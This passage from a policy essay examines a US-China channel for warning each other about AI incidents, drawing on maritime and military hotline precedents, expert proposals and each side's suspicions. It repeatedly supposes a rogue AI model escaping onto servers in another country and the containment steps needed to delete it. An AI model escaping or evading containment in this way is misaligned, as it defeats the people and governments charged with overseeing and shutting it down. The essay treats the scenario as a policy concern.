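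The contrast between the soldiers and the diplomats in 2023 also somewhat supports running the channel through Bessent and He, who already know each other from trade talks. But neither man commands the agencies that would have to find a rogue AI, so someone would still have to pass the message on.

### What keeps a channel alive

The maritime agreement did not prevent the collision in 2001, but the two militaries were still meeting under it more than twenty years later. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a study by Godek and Elmgren for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the agreement as a model for AI. They conclude that the two countries can sustain a dialogue about shared risks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical or strategic. They recommend a standing body for AI and want lines of communication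 in place before a crisis.

China cancelled even the maritime talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. Beijing could show its anger this way because Washington valued the talks. If Washington valued an AI channel, Beijing could do the same with it, and either government might suspend it just when relations had become dangerous.

The 2026 dialogue only partly meets Godek and Elmgren's conditions. It has some regularity because it is part of the trade consultations, which held their eighth round in September. But the two governments set a date for only one more exchange, and a promised meeting may not happen, as when no second round followed Geneva. A tariff dispute that halted the trade talks could also halt the AI talks. The next opportunity for progress is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when the presidents will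 also have tariffs to settle.

The dialogue's scope is broad, since "risks and benefits" could include almost anything to do with AI. The incident channel better fits the condition of a narrow scope, and it might last longer if the governments kept it separate from the dialogue, so that a quarrel over chips or job losses did not interrupt it.

A Tsinghua scholar whose views appear in AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and proposes several smaller projects. Technical experts could compare how they test models. The two governments could agree on terms and run exercises on AI incidents, together or in parallel. Parallel exercises would be the easiest to arrange, because each country could work through the same simulated escape on its own and tell the other only what it would have needed to know in a real one. That would probably expose most of the gaps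 in the table above without revealing how either country tracks AI models.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) emphasise regular contact. Staff who exchanged routine messages would learn who answered, how long translation took and which details the other side always asked for. They could practise on small incidents such as the break-ins of 2026. Small incidents also let a government show, with little at stake, that it reports honestly, which would be some evidence of how it would behave in a large one.

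The heads of two American AI companies want countries to go further. On 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that countries should start with agreements all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He said they should then build ways to verify each other's promises and, after that, a global system of alerts. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. The US and China have started with alerts, the last of Amodei's steps. Alerts can work without verification as long as both sides want to send them, but verification would make them easier to believe.

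A global system would also deal better with an AI that moved to a third country, but the US government is unlikely to support one soon. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, responded to the September agreement by writing that dialogue with other countries must not drift towards global governance of AI.

### Do the two governments fear losing control of AI?

Chinese leaders publicly discuss the risk of losing control of AI more often than American leaders do. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. China's national emergency plan, revised earlier that year, includes AI among the risks to prepare for. In September 2025 Chinese standards officials published an AI safety framework that lists loss of control as a danger.

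These documents show that Chinese officials have considered the problem, but they are weaker evidence that Beijing would make sacrifices to avoid it. China's emergency plan covers many kinds of disaster, and officials may be thinking mainly of fraud, data leaks or political unrest when they write about risks from AI. The phrase "human control" also commits a government to very little. Roytburg points out that Xi's words in Washington closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, and that his words let Beijing look responsible while Trump rejected new guardrails.

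The American evidence is mixed. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. In its AI Action Plan, published two months later, the administration told agencies to prepare for AI incidents, though mostly for failures and attacks more ordinary than a loss of control.

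Bessent, who negotiated the channel, said in June 2026 that the biggest risk from AI was that China would get ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, shortly before he proposed the notifications, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After the Shenzhen meeting, he argued that America's technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were using for cyberattacks.

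An American official can fear a rogue AI and still fear China more. Such an official would want a warning line, since it does not slow American companies down, and would resist anything that did. This fits what the two governments have agreed so far. It also suggests that the agreement is weak evidence of how they would behave at hour 14, when containing the AI would require one of them to give something up.

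### Suspicions on both sides

Chinese officials have long suspected that Americans use safety as a reason to hold China back. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that measures "pursued in the name of safety" must not become a way to deny countries technology. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in Washington, but the US Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and extended them to data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

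A reasonable reply is that Washington does not need a safety dialogue to contain China, because it already restricts chips openly and can do so without Beijing's consent. A duty to report escaped models would not reduce Chinese companies' access to chips, and China would gain from hearing about American accidents, since American companies have the strongest models.

The reply is less convincing for the rest of the dialogue. If the two countries moved from comparing tests to requiring them, the rules might favour a few rich American companies with closed models over the open models that China promotes. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also support the talks for a reason that Beijing fears, which is that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington,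 but a Chinese security official who read it would have a good reason to tell the Americans as little as possible.

American sceptics worry that China would collect American warnings and send none of its own. China sent diplomats to lead its side in Geneva in 2024, and some Americans inferred that it wanted a political forum more than a technical discussion. Sceptics can also point to the calls China left unanswered in 2001 and 2023, the information it hid about COVID-19, and the contrast between Xi's warnings about keeping AI under control and China's effort to catch up.

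That could well happen, but the United States would lose little by finding out. A warning about an American model on Chinese servers would be worth sending even if Beijing never sent one in return, because only China can switch those servers off. China would have a selfish reason to act on the warning if it believed the model also endangered China. Xiao argues on similar grounds that the two countries can cooperate on practical matters while they compete, without either having to trust the other's general intentions.

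The two suspicions are hardest to answer when a single exchange raises both. An American warning would be most useful for stopping a rogue AI if it named the servers, described the model and asked for proof of deletion. But to a suspicious Chinese official, that warning would also look like an attempt to inspect a Chinese data centre. If Beijing protected its secrets by replying only that it had solved the problem, a suspicious American official would conclude that China had kept the model.
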